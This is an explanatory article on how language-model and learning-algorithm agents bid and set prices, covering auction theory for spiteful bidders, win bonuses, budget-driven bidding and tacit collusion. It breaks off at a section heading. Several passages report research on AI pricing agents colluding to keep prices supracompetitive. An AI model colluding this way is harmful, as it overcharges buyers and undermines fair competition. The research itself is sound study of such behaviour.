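# How language-model and algorithmic agents bid in auctions and markets: overbidding, relative standing and collusion

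## What can a bidding agent be trying to do?

A bidding agent is a computer program that decides, for a person or a firm, how much to offer for an item or what price to charge for one. In online advertising, for example, an auction for a slot usually takes a fraction of a second, and advertisers commonly leave the bids to software (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*). Sellers also use software to set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have since adopted pricing tools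 built on generative AI.

Economic theory describes exactly how a bidder behaves if it seeks only profit. Researchers who put software agents into auctions and markets have looked for three departures from this behaviour: agents may pay too much, give up profit to do better than a rival, or work together to keep bids low or prices high. To recognise any of these, researchers need to know what the profit-seeking bid would have been and what the agent was rewarded for or instructed to do.

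### Auctions and the profit-seeking bid

An item's value to a bidder is the most the item is worth to it, and the bidder's surplus is that value minus the price. Values are private when no bidder would change its own value after learning another bidder's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where the value of the evening is a matter of taste. Values for drilling rights are not private, because the oil in the ground is the same for every company and a rival's geological survey could change a company's estimate of what the rights are worth.

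In a first-price auction each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A second-price auction runs the same way except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In a clock auction the price rises in steps and bidders drop out until one is left, who pays the price at which the last rival quit. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, run theirs from a price of zero in steps of 0.5, and at every step each language model answers "stay" or "exit". (Some economists use "clock auction" for the Dutch format, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it.)

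Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one bidder's value is 0.6. In the second-price auction, its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding 0.7 instead of 0.6 changes the result only if the rival bids between the two, and then the bidder wins at a loss. Bidding 0.5 instead of 0.6 changes the result only if the rival bids between 0.5 and 0.6, and then the bidder misses an item it could have bought for less than 0.6. So a bidder who cares only about profit does best to bid exactly 0.6, whatever the rival does. The economist William Vickrey proved this in 1961, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) recounts. For the same reason, the bidder in a clock auction does best to stay in until the price reaches 0.6.

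In the first-price auction, a bidder with a value of 0.6 earns nothing by winning with a bid of 0.6. To profit, it has to bid below its value, which economists call shading. A lower bid raises the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning. Suppose the rival bids half its own value. A bid of b, up to 0.5, then wins when the rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b, so the expected profit is 2b × (0.6 − b). This is largest at b = 0.3. The same calculation for any other value v gives v/2, so when one bidder bids half its value, the other's best response is to do the same. Half of value is therefore the equilibrium bid, meaning the best bid for each bidder when the other reasons in the same way.

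With n bidders, each bidder's equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of its value, which is two thirds with three bidders and four fifths with five. Some designers build shading directly into their agents. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) studies markets in which language-model agents bid to carry out the next step of a task, and it multiplies each agent's value by a factor of at least 0 and below 1. In the two-bidder example, that factor would be 0.5.

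The table gives the expected results for the bidder with value 0.6, against a rival who bids half its value in the first-price auction and its full value in the second-price auction.

| Bid | First-price: chance of winning | First-price: expected profit | Second-price: chance of winning | Second-price: expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.18** | 0.3 | 0.135 |
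| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | **0.18** |
| 0.7 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.7 | 0.175 |

Bidding 0.1 too high costs 0.02 in the first-price auction and only 0.005 in the second-price auction. So an agent that learns from its profits would get a fairly weak signal that it had bid above its value in the second-price auction.

A bidder's highest expected profit is the same in both formats. A bidder with value 0.6 who wins pays 0.3 in the first-price auction, and in the second-price auction pays the rival's value, which averages 0.3 when it is below 0.6. The seller's expected revenue is one third in both. Under Vickrey's revenue-equivalence theorem, which Roger Myerson later extended, any two auctions that give the item to the bidder who values it most bring the seller the same expected revenue. This holds if the bidders' values are independent draws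 from the same distribution, if bidders judge a gamble by its average payoff, and if a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to pay nothing. The theorem also assumes that each bidder cares only about its own profit. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) shows that revenue equivalence fails for bidders who dislike a rival's surplus.

### Price competition

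Sellers who post prices face the same trade-off, since a lower price wins more customers but earns less from each. If two firms sell an identical good at the same unit cost and choose their prices once, either can take the whole market by slightly undercutting any price above cost, so the equilibrium price equals cost. If the goods differ a little, the equilibrium price is somewhat higher than cost. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulate, with a unit cost of 1, the one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would set, is about 1.93. Any price above the one-shot equilibrium is supracompetitive. To compare markets, Calvano and colleagues put profits on a scale where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

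When the same firms compete repeatedly, fear of a price war can keep prices above the level they would set if they competed only once. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, consider two firms selling identical goods. If both keep to a high price, they split a profit of π in every period. A firm that undercuts the other takes nearly all of π once, then earns nothing in the price war that follows. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping to the high price is then worth (π/2)/(1 − δ), which is at least π whenever δ is at least 1/2. With n firms the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by undercutting. Above the threshold, any price from cost up to the monopoly price can last, and the theory does not determine which one will.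 This is tacit collusion, which needs no communication between the firms, unlike explicit collusion, which relies on messages or an agreement. It requires only that the firms be patient and interested in their own profit.

### Reward numbers and sentences

The experiments use two sorts of program, which get their objectives in different ways. A learning algorithm estimates the reward from each available bid or price, usually picks the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. After each round it receives a reward, which is a number, and updates its estimate for the action it took. Calvano and colleagues use a standard algorithm of this type, Q-learning, and set the reward to the profit in each period (price minus cost, times the quantity sold). The algorithm's objective is only the sum of these rewards over time, with later periods counting slightly less. If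 the programmer changed the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the same code would learn to win. Learning this way is slow, and at the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, two such algorithms needed 850,000 periods on average before their behaviour settled.

A language-model agent reads its situation as text and replies with a bid or a price. In Fish and colleagues' design, the model receives a new prompt every period. The prompt contains the goal, the product's cost, the prices, sales and profits of the last 100 periods, and the notes the model wrote for itself in the previous period. The model replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price. The goal is a written instruction that the model's "TOP PRIORITY" is to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run. Shah and colleagues give their bidders a similar instruction: "Your top priority is to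 place a bid that maximizes your expected profit."

A language-model agent can start trading sensibly at once. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compares a language model with a learning algorithm in a simulated market where participants trade electricity with one another. The language model achieved more trade in the first episodes because it didn't have to explore at random first. When the researchers then changed the environment, the learning algorithm's results dropped sharply and the language model's held up better.

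A prompt instruction defines the objective less precisely than a reward does. The traders in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) are instructed to maximise profit, but not told how to weigh the chance of a trade against the gain from it, which is the trade-off involved in shading a bid. How the model makes that trade-off depends on its training, first to predict text and then to produce replies that people rate highly. Neither stage rewarded it for profit in an auction. It is therefore an open question whether a language model instructed to maximise profit is actually pursuing profit, and this question does not arise in the same way for a learning algorithm.

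### Four aims

Designers can give an agent at least four aims: its own profit, its profit relative to its rivals', the largest number of wins, or the joint profit of itself and its rivals. The table scores three outcomes of a first-price auction under each aim, again for the agent with value 0.6. In the last column, a rival with value 0.8 outbids the agent and pays 0.4.

| Aim | What counts | Agent wins, pays 0.3 | Agent wins, pays 0.55 | Rival wins, pays 0.4 |
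|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | Own surplus | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Relative profit | Own surplus minus the rival's | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.40 |
| Winning | 1 for each win | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint profit | Own surplus plus the rival's | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Under three of the four aims, an agent places the same value on any given win. The three differ in how the agent values an auction it loses. A profit-seeker is indifferent to a lost auction, an agent with a relative aim counts it as a negative, and an agent with a joint aim counts it as a positive.

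An agent with the relative aim maximizes its own surplus minus α times its rival's, where α is the spite weight. The table sets α to 1, and at α = 0 the agent maximizes only its own profit. The motive for spite can be entirely commercial. In a closed market, for example, a competitor's loss today is likely to bring gains for oneself later (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2005, *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*). In equilibrium, spiteful bidders bid more aggressively than profit-seekers, and in second-price auctions they bid above their own value.

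An agent that counts only wins has no reason to shade its bids, because the price does not affect its score. But an agent can win more often and still earn less. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the payments company Visa, had eleven language models each play a merchant selling to 24 simulated customers against three rule-based competitors. GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, won 76.0% of its auctions and earned $1,936. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest setting, won only 67.8% but earned $2,976, because it made more on each sale. Gemini 3.1 Pro won most often, at 77.9%, and earned $2,614, though the difference between its profit and that of Opus was not statistically significant. All of these models had the same stated goal, total profit. So many wins at thin margins do not show that an agent was aiming to win, since it may simply have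 been worse at judging how much it could charge.

A cartel aims for joint profit. If the two bidders in the example arranged for the one with the higher value to win at a price of almost zero, their combined expected surplus would double from one third to two thirds, all of it at the seller's expense. But the price-war calculation also applies to repeated auctions, so patient bidders may keep their bids low even when each cares only about its own profit. Low bids, like frequent wins, are therefore not a reliable guide to what a bidder is trying to do.

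### Above what?

Whether a bid counts as "overbidding" depends on the benchmark. If the bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.45 in the first-price auction, the bid is 50% above the equilibrium bid of 0.3. It is still below value, so winning is profitable, but expected profit falls from 0.18 to 0.135. In a second-price auction, the same bid is an underbid because the equilibrium bid equals the bidder's value. Shah and colleagues measure first-price bids against the equilibrium bid and second-price bids against value, so a bidder may "overbid" in their first-price auctions without risking a loss.

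The benchmark also depends on the set-up. For a value of 0.6, a first-price bid of 0.4 is too high against one rival, right against two and too low against four. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiments, both bidders value the item at 1 in every round. With no uncertainty about the rival's value, a bidder gains almost nothing from shading, and the one-shot equilibrium is the highest bid available below value, 0.95. A bid of 0.7 would be an underbid there, but an overbid in the example with uniform values, where a bidder with a value of 1 has an equilibrium bid of 0.5 against one rival.

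These benchmarks all apply to bidders who seek their own profit. An agent that cares about its profit relative to its rivals' has a different equilibrium bid, which is above 0.3 in the first-price auction. Such an agent could bid above the profit-seeker's benchmark without making a mistake.

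## What does auction theory predict for spiteful bidders?

In the model of Morgan and colleagues, the winner's payoff is its own surplus, and each loser's payoff is minus the spite weight α times the winner's surplus. The loser's payoff describes its objective; losers pay nothing. The other assumptions are standard: each bidder knows only its own value, values are drawn independently from one distribution, each bidder maximizes its expected payoff, and all bidders have the same α and know it.

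In a second-price auction against a rival that is not spiteful and bids its value, a bidder with value 0.6 and α = 1 maximizes the difference between its expected profit and the rival's by bidding 0.8. If it bid its value, its expected profit would be 0.18 and the rival's 0.08, a difference of 0.10. Bidding 0.8 reduces its own expected profit to 0.16, because it sometimes wins at a loss. But the rival's falls further, to 0.02, because the rival now wins only with a value above 0.8 and pays 0.8 when it does. The difference rises to 0.14, so bidding one's value is no longer the best policy against every rival. A spiteful rival won't bid its value either, so the equilibrium has to be derived separately.

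### Two bidders in a first-price auction

Suppose both values are uniform between 0 and 1 and both bidders use the same rule b(·), under which a higher value means a higher bid. A bidder with value v can choose its bid by asking which value x it should bid as if it had. Bidding b(x) beats every rival whose value t is below x, which happens with probability x. The expected payoff is

x(v − b(x)) − α ∫ₓ¹ (t − b(t)) dt.

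The first term is the bidder's own expected profit. The second, the spite term, adds up the rival's surplus over all the values at which the rival wins.

Raising x slightly has three effects. The bidder wins a few more auctions, each worth v − b(x). It pays a little more in the auctions it was already winning, which costs x·b′(x). And it takes those extra wins from a rival who would have earned x − b(x), which is worth α(x − b(x)) to a spiteful bidder. In equilibrium the bidder can do no better than to bid according to its true value, so the three effects must cancel at x = v:

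(1 + α)(v − b(v)) = v·b′(v).

If the bid is a fixed fraction k of value, the equation becomes (1 + α)(1 − k) = k, so k = (1 + α)/(2 + α). With this k, the slope of the payoff at any x is v − x, so the payoff rises until x reaches v and falls afterwards. This confirms that the bid is a best reply.

At α = 0 a bidder bids half its value, as a profit-seeker does. At α = 1 it bids two thirds of its value, so a bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.40 instead of 0.30. It still wins whenever it has the higher value, but its expected profit falls from 0.18 to 0.12.

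### Two bidders in a second-price auction

Here the winner pays the other bid, so the two terms change places in one respect: the bidder's own bid now sets the rival's price and has no effect on its own. The expected payoff is

∫₀ˣ (v − b(t)) dt − α ∫ₓ¹ (t − b(x)) dt.

Again three effects must cancel at x = v. The extra wins are worth v − b(v) to the bidder. They also remove rival surplus worth α(v − b(v)). And in the auctions the bidder still loses, which have probability 1 − v, the rival pays more, which is worth α(1 − v)b′(v). Rearranged, the condition is

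(1 + α)(b(v) − v) = α(1 − v)b′(v).

The right-hand side is positive for every value below 1, so the bid must be above value. Try adding a fixed share c of the distance between v and 1, so that b(v) = v + c(1 − v). Then (1 + α)c = α(1 − c), which gives c = α/(1 + 2α) and

b(v) = ((1 + α)v + α)/(1 + 2α).

At α = 1, the bidder bids its value plus a third of the distance from that value to 1. With a value of 0.6, it bids 0.73. It loses money when the rival's value is between 0.4 and 0.6, because the rival then bids between 0.6 and 0.73. Its expected profit is 0.04, compared with 0.18 when neither bidder is spiteful.

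A spiteful bidder has two reasons not to bid even higher. It might win and overpay, and because its rival is also overbidding, winning might spare the rival a loss. The second reason explains why the equilibrium bid of 0.73 is below 0.80, the best reply to a rival who bids its value.

### Who overbids most

At α = 1, a spiteful bidder with value v bids v/6 more than a profit-seeker in the first-price auction. This excess rises from 0.03 at a value of 0.2 to 0.15 at a value of 0.9. In the second-price auction the excess is (1 − v)/3, which falls from 0.27 to 0.03 over the same range.

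The pattern reverses because the two formats offer different ways of hurting a rival. In a first-price auction, a bidder can hurt a rival only by winning in its place. The rival that a slightly higher bid would beat has about the same value v as the bidder and would have earned v − b(v). This surplus grows with v, so a bidder with a low value can deprive rivals of very little, and spite barely affects its bid.

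In a second-price auction, a spiteful bidder can also hurt its rival when it loses, because its bid raises the price the rival pays. It has more reason to overbid when its value is low, because it will probably lose and set the rival's price, with little risk of having to buy. A bidder with the highest possible value has no one left to overcharge, so it bids exactly its value. A bidder that simply enjoyed winning would instead add the same amount to its bid at every value. Risk aversion can produce exactly the same first-price bids as spite, but it leaves second-price bids equal to value.

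### More than two bidders

With n bidders and uniform values, Morgan and colleagues find a first-price equilibrium bid of

b(v) = (1 − 1/(n + α(n − 1)))v.

With α = 1 and a value of 0.6, a spiteful bidder bids 0.48 when there are three bidders and 0.53 when there are five. The profit-seeking bids are 0.40 and 0.48. Spite adds less as the number of bidders grows because competition has already removed most of the surplus that a spiteful bidder would want to deny its rivals.

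The second-price bid does not depend on the number of bidders, n. Raising a bid slightly changes the winner if the strongest rival has almost the same value as the bidder, and changes the price if exactly one rival has a higher value. Otherwise it has no effect. Both cases require the remaining n − 2 bidders to have lower values, and the probability of that appears on both sides of the equilibrium condition and cancels out. At α = 1, for example, a bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.73 whether there are two bidders or five.

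Values need not be uniform. If F(v) is the probability that a value is at most v, the general equilibrium bids are

first-price: b(v) = v − ∫₀ᵛ F(t)^m dt / F(v)^m, where m = (n − 1)(1 + α)

second-price: b(v) = v + ∫ᵥ¹ (1 − F(t))^k dt / (1 − F(v))^k, where k = (1 + α)/α.

In *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes*, Chen and Kempe (2012) describe a spiteful bidder's first-price bid as the expected highest of m values drawn from below the bidder's own value, and the second-price bid as the expected lowest of k values drawn from above it. Neither m nor k has to be a whole number. For a profit-seeker with n − 1 rivals, m = n − 1. Spite multiplies m by 1 + α, so at α = 1 a bidder with one rival in a first-price auction bids as a profit-seeker with two rivals would.

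Chen and Kempe also consider bidders who are spiteful towards only some of their rivals. If each bidder has spite weight α towards d of its n − 1 rivals, their formulas give the same bids as a weight of αd/(n − 1) towards all of them. For example, if each of five bidders has α = 1 towards one rival, the equivalent weight is 1/4. In the second-price auction, a bidder with value 0.6 then bids 0.67, compared with 0.73 if every bidder had α = 1 towards all four rivals.

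### The clock auction

With two bidders, a clock auction gives the same result as a sealed second-price auction. As the price rises, each bidder learns that the other's value is not among the lowest, but this does not change the trade-off between overpaying and raising the rival's price. The bidder with value 0.6 and α = 1 stays in until the price reaches 0.73.

A bidder that drops out while at least two others remain does not set the final price, so it cannot raise what the winner pays by staying a little longer. In the equilibrium that Morgan and colleagues construct, as long as three or more bidders are active, each leaves when the price reaches its own value. Once only two are left, each stays until the price reaches the amount it would bid in a sealed second-price auction. Suppose three bidders have values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The first leaves at 0.3, the second stays until 0.73, and the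 third wins at that price.

If the bidder with value 0.3 stayed past 0.6 to spite the eventual winner, the winner would pay less. The bidder with value 0.6 would leave at 0.6, thinking that two others were still competing, and the winner would then face a weaker opponent in the last stage.

Morgan and colleagues note that the equilibrium in which only the last two bidders overbid is one of a continuum. In the others, bidders leave at higher or lower prices in the early stages, but none stays beyond the price it would accept in a two-way contest. So early exits at value and early overbidding are both consistent with spite.

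### Revenue

When all bidders are equally spiteful, a higher value still means a higher bid, so spite changes the price but not who wins. For two bidders with uniform values, the higher value averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. Without spite, the expected price is 1/3 in both first-price and second-price auctions. At α = 1, the winner of a first-price auction pays two thirds of its value, so the price averages 4/9. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the other bidder's bid, which averages 1/3 + (1/3)(2/3) = 5/9. The bidders' combined expected surplus therefore falls from 1/3 to 2/9 in the first-price auction and to 1/9 in the second-price auction.

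The second-price auction earns more because it gives bidders an additional way to hurt one another. For n bidders with uniform values, its revenue advantage is

α / ((n + α(n − 1))(1 + 2α)).

With five bidders and α = 1, the second-price auction's revenue advantage is only 0.04 (0.78, against 0.74 for the first-price auction). Morgan and colleagues describe the advantage as shrinking when α grows, but with two bidders, by their formula, it rises until α = 1 and then shrinks. The clock auction earns the same as the sealed second-price auction because the bidder with the second-highest value determines the price in both.

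Morgan and colleagues prove the ranking for any number of bidders and any smooth distribution of values, if α is at most 1. In *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (2012), Tang and Sandholm later gave a short proof for two bidders with uniform values. The ranking also holds if a loser resents the surplus of one representative rival, whether or not that rival won.

### Complete malice

Brandt and colleagues use a different scale. Their bidder puts a weight of 1 − β on its own profit and β on its rivals' losses, so that it maximises

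(1 − β) × own surplus − β × rivals' surplus.

Dividing by 1 − β does not change which bid is best, and it turns this into the payoff of Morgan and colleagues with α = β/(1 − β). Equal weights, β = 1/2, correspond to α = 1. With uniform values, the first-price bid becomes (n − 1)v/(n − β) and the second-price bid (v + β)/(1 + β). The β scale can include β = 1, which the α scale reaches only in the limit. A bidder with β = 1 cares only about minimising its rivals' profit, and Brandt and colleagues call it completely malicious.

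The table gives the results for two bidders with uniform values. The bids are those of a bidder with value 0.6.

| α | β | First-price bid | Second-price bid | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
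| no limit | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the first-price auction, bids approach value as spite grows, which Brandt and colleagues describe as bidders becoming "more truthful". A malicious bidder does not care what it pays, so it would outbid a rival who was bidding below value, to deny that rival a profit. But it would not want to outbid a rival who was about to win at a loss. Bidding exactly one's value is therefore the only rule that neither bidder would want to abandon.

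Revenue equivalence returns at β = 1, and not only for uniform values. In the first-price auction, the winner pays its whole value, so the seller receives the highest value. In the second-price auction, a malicious bidder bids the average of the possible values above its own. The winner pays the bid of the bidder with the second-highest value, which equals the expected highest value, given the second-highest. The winner sometimes pays more than its value and sometimes less, but on average it pays its value. In both formats, the seller therefore captures the whole surplus on average.

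Vetsikas and Jennings (2007), in *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions*, extend this to sales of m identical items where each bidder needs only one. They consider two pricing rules, under which all winners pay either the lowest winning bid or the highest losing bid. Charging the lowest winning bid generalises the first-price auction, and bidders then bid above their values once β exceeds 1/m, which cannot happen with a single item. When winners pay the highest losing bid, bids depend on neither the number of bidders nor the number of items. For uniform values, the formulas give the two rules equal revenue at β = 1/m. Charging the highest losing bid earns more when β is lower, and charging the lowest winning bid earns more when it is higher. With one item, revenues are equal at β = 1, so the return of revenue equivalence under complete malice is a special case of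 this result. Vetsikas and Jennings also show that a bidder gains nothing by buying extra items to keep them from rivals, as long as the others bid according to the equilibrium.

### Unequal spite

These results all assume that everyone is equally spiteful. Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, drop that assumption for two bidders, A and B, with uniform values and known spite weights between 0 and 1. If B bids a fraction r of its value in a first-price auction, A's best reply is to bid a fraction

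1/(2 + α_A(1 − 1/r))

of its own. The less B bids, the more surplus it keeps when it wins, and the more a spiteful A gains by outbidding it. Suppose that B is not spiteful at all and bids half its value. With α_A = 0.5, A then bids two thirds of its value, the same as it would with α = 1 against an equally spiteful rival.

Solving for both bidders at once, Sharma and Sandholm find that A uses the ordinary formula with α replaced by an "expressed" spite weight of

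α_A(1 − α_B)/(1 − α_A).

The same replacement works in the second-price auction. It exaggerates differences between the bidders, so true weights of 0.5 and 0.1 become expressed weights of 0.9 and 0.06. To work out its bid, a bidder would have to know or learn its rival's spite as well as its own. In Sharma and Sandholm's simulations, bidders who kept adjusting to each other's expressed spite quickly settled on the equilibrium values.

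When bidders are unequally spiteful, the item can go to the one who values it less. Suppose A values the item at 0.9 and has a spite weight of 0.1, while B values it at 0.7 and has a spite weight of 0.7. In the first-price auction, A bids 0.46 and B bids 0.53, so B wins.

Sharma and Sandholm also report that the revenue ranking can reverse. For spite weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they calculate revenue of 0.63 in the first-price auction and 0.49 in the second-price auction. However, their revenue formulas allow a bidder's probability of winning to exceed 1. With that corrected, the same bids bring in about 0.50 and 0.46. The first-price bids are a more serious problem. The less spiteful bidder never bids above 0.50, but the formula has the more spiteful one bidding up to 0.90, when it could cut every bid above 0.50 to just over 0.50 and still win every time. If it did so and nothing else changed,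 first-price revenue would fall to about 0.41, below the second-price figure, and the reversal would disappear in this example. The misallocation example survives the same correction, since B needs to bid only slightly more than A's highest possible bid of 0.51.

### The dollar auction

In the auctions described so far, a loser pays nothing. In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, two bidders take turns raising their bids for a dollar. When one stops, the other gets the dollar, and both pay their own last bids. A bidder that has been outbid can always think that another five cents might still win the dollar. In experiments, the dollar usually sells for well over a dollar.

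Profit-seekers who reason ahead should not escalate, as Barry O'Neill proved in 1986 for bidders with limited budgets. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two bidders with $2.50 each, for whom the right opening bid is $0.60. With steps of five cents, a bidder will raise by at most $0.95 to win the dollar. A bidder at $1.55 can therefore profitably jump to $2.50, which nobody can beat, and a bidder at $0.60 can profitably jump to $1.55. The second bidder, still at zero, would have to spend more than a dollar to stop the first from making that jump, so it passes and the first bidder earns $0.40.

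Waniek and colleagues then replace the second bidder with a malicious one, whom the first bidder takes for an ordinary profit-seeker. The malicious bidder answers the first bidder's $0.60 with $0.65. The first bidder still believes it is in a winning position and jumps to $1.55. The malicious bidder then bids its whole budget of $2.50. The first bidder loses $1.55. The malicious bidder pays $2.50 for a dollar and so loses $1.50, but it does not care about its own loss.

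A bidder doesn't have to be malicious to do this. Each further round of escalation costs both bidders $0.95, so a second bidder wants to continue to the end if its α is above 1 and is indifferent if α = 1. With a lower α, it may still make one expensive raise. In the $2.50 example, a second bidder with α above 0.55 would answer a bid of $0.60 with $1.55. The first bidder would then give up and lose $0.60 instead of gaining $0.40.

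A malicious bidder with a smaller budget can cause a profit-seeking opponent to lose more money. If the malicious bidder has the larger budget, the profit-seeker bids at most $0.95 before giving up, and loses that amount. If the malicious bidder has the smaller budget, say $2.00, the profit-seeker keeps bidding because it knows it can win. It ends up paying $2.05 for the dollar, a loss of $1.05.

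This escalation depends on the first bidder not knowing the other's spite. *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2017) assumes that both bidders know each other's spite. Two bidders with α of at least 1 still escalate, and with budgets of $2.50 each, their final bids are $2.50 and $1.50. But a less spiteful bidder usually stays out when it faces a strongly spiteful one, which then wins the dollar with the minimum bid. The less spiteful bidder competes only if budgets are small relative to the prize, for instance below about $1.48 when its α is 1/3 and bids rise in five-cent steps. Two mildly spiteful bidders usually stop after a single bid, as profit-seekers would.

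### Known values, shared values and repeated auctions

The sealed-bid formulas also apply only when bidders don't know one another's values. Sharma and Sandholm analyze a case in which two bidders know that their values are 5 and 10, and both have a spite weight of 0.1. In a first-price auction, any price between about 5.5 and 9.5 can be an equilibrium, depending on how high the weaker bidder is determined to push the price. In a clock auction, the price rises to 9.5 because the weaker bidder can safely stay in until just before the stronger one would rather lose. Brandt and colleagues find that revealing the bidders' values lowers revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price auctions.

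Morgan and colleagues leave open how spite affects bidding when bidders are unsure what an item is worth and could learn from one another's estimates, as in auctions for drilling rights. An overbid made to raise a rival's price could then also mislead the rival about the item's value, and the formulas don't account for that effect.

These predictions also assume a single auction. A bidder that will meet the same rivals again might hold back for fear of retaliation, or punish a rival now to change how that rival bids later. The spite weight alone would then not be enough to predict its bids.

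## Does an agent rewarded for winning or rank bid like a spiteful one?

An agent rewarded for its own profit minus its rivals' profit is spiteful in exactly the sense of the formulas above. Designers often reward something else, such as each win, the number of wins a budget will buy, the return on money spent, or a place in a final ranking. Most of these rewards can also raise bids above the profit-seeking level, but for each one the size of the increase depends differently on the agent's value, the number of rivals and the auction format. In the examples below, values are again uniform between 0 and 1, and there are two bidders unless otherwise stated.

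### A bonus for each win

If an agent's reward is its profit plus a bonus w whenever it wins, then winning at price p is worth v + w − p, the same as for a profit-seeker with value v + w. In a second-price auction the agent therefore bids v + w. In a first-price auction where every bidder has the same bonus, the bonus raises every bid by w. The equilibrium bid is w + (n − 1)v/n with n bidders, or w + v/2 with two.

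Distinguishing a bonus for winning from spite requires bids at several values, because the two motives can produce the same bid at a single value. With a bonus of w = 0.1 and a value of 0.6, the first-price bid is 0.40, the same as that of a spiteful bidder with α = 1. At a value of 0.2, the bonus produces a higher bid than spite does (0.20 versus 0.13), and at 0.9 it produces a lower one (0.55 versus 0.60).

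A bidder with a bonus of 0.1 and a value below 0.2 bids more than its value in the first-price auction, because it will accept a small loss in exchange for the bonus. With five bidders, it overbids at every value below 0.5. A spiteful bidder never bids above its value in the equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction, even when it is completely malicious.

The bonus also preserves revenue equivalence. With w = 0.1, revenue is 0.43 in both formats, whereas with spite at α = 1 it is 0.44 in the first-price auction and 0.56 in the second-price auction.

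A fixed penalty for losing has the same effect as a bonus for winning, since only the difference between the two outcomes matters. Morgan and colleagues contrast their model with one by Das Varma, in which a loser suffers a fixed loss that depends on who won. If the loss is the same whoever wins, Das Varma's model is equivalent to one with a bonus for winning. Vetsikas and Jennings suggest that a "love for winning" may partly explain bidding wars on eBay, and use this to motivate a model of spite. But a love of winning is closer to a bonus, and a bonus model predicts different bids from a spite model.

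### As many wins as a budget allows

If the agent counts only wins and money does not matter at all, it has no reason to stop below the highest bid the rules allow. Designers therefore usually add a limit. Suppose the agent takes part in a long series of second-price auctions with a total budget B. Let p_j be the highest rival bid in auction j, and let x_j be 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it does not. The agent maximises Σx_j subject to Σp_j x_j ≤ B. With a Lagrange multiplier μ on the budget, this becomes maximising

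Σ x_j (1 − μp_j) + μB.

The multiplier μ is the number of extra wins that one more unit of money would buy. Auction j is worth winning exactly when p_j is below 1/μ, so the agent can win all of those auctions, and no others, by bidding 1/μ every time, regardless of how much it values the item.

For example, suppose the rival bids its value and the agent's budget averages 0.08 per auction. A constant bid of b costs b²/2 per auction on average, so the agent can afford to bid 0.4. It wins 40% of the auctions and earns an average profit of 0.12 per auction. A profit-seeking agent with the same budget would bid 0.69 times its value, win 35% of the auctions and earn 0.15. The agent rewarded for winning overbids when its value is below 0.4 and underbids when its value is above 0.4.

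The constant bid rises with the number of rivals, because the agent wins less often and the same budget can support a higher bid in each auction. If all the rivals bid their values, the constant bid is 0.40 with one rival, 0.49 with two and 0.63 with four.

In a first-price auction, the agent also ignores its value and bids what a profit-seeker with value 1/μ would bid. Against a rival that bids half its own value, an agent with a budget of 0.08 per auction always bids 0.2.

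These calculations take the rivals' bids as given, so they describe a best reply rather than an equilibrium. They also assume that the agent knows μ. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Google, explains that bidding software can estimate the multipliers from past data and correct them as it goes, lowering its bids when it spends faster than the budget allows and raising them when it spends too slowly. A sudden rise in bids may therefore mean only that the agent has money left.

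### Buying a share of the auctions

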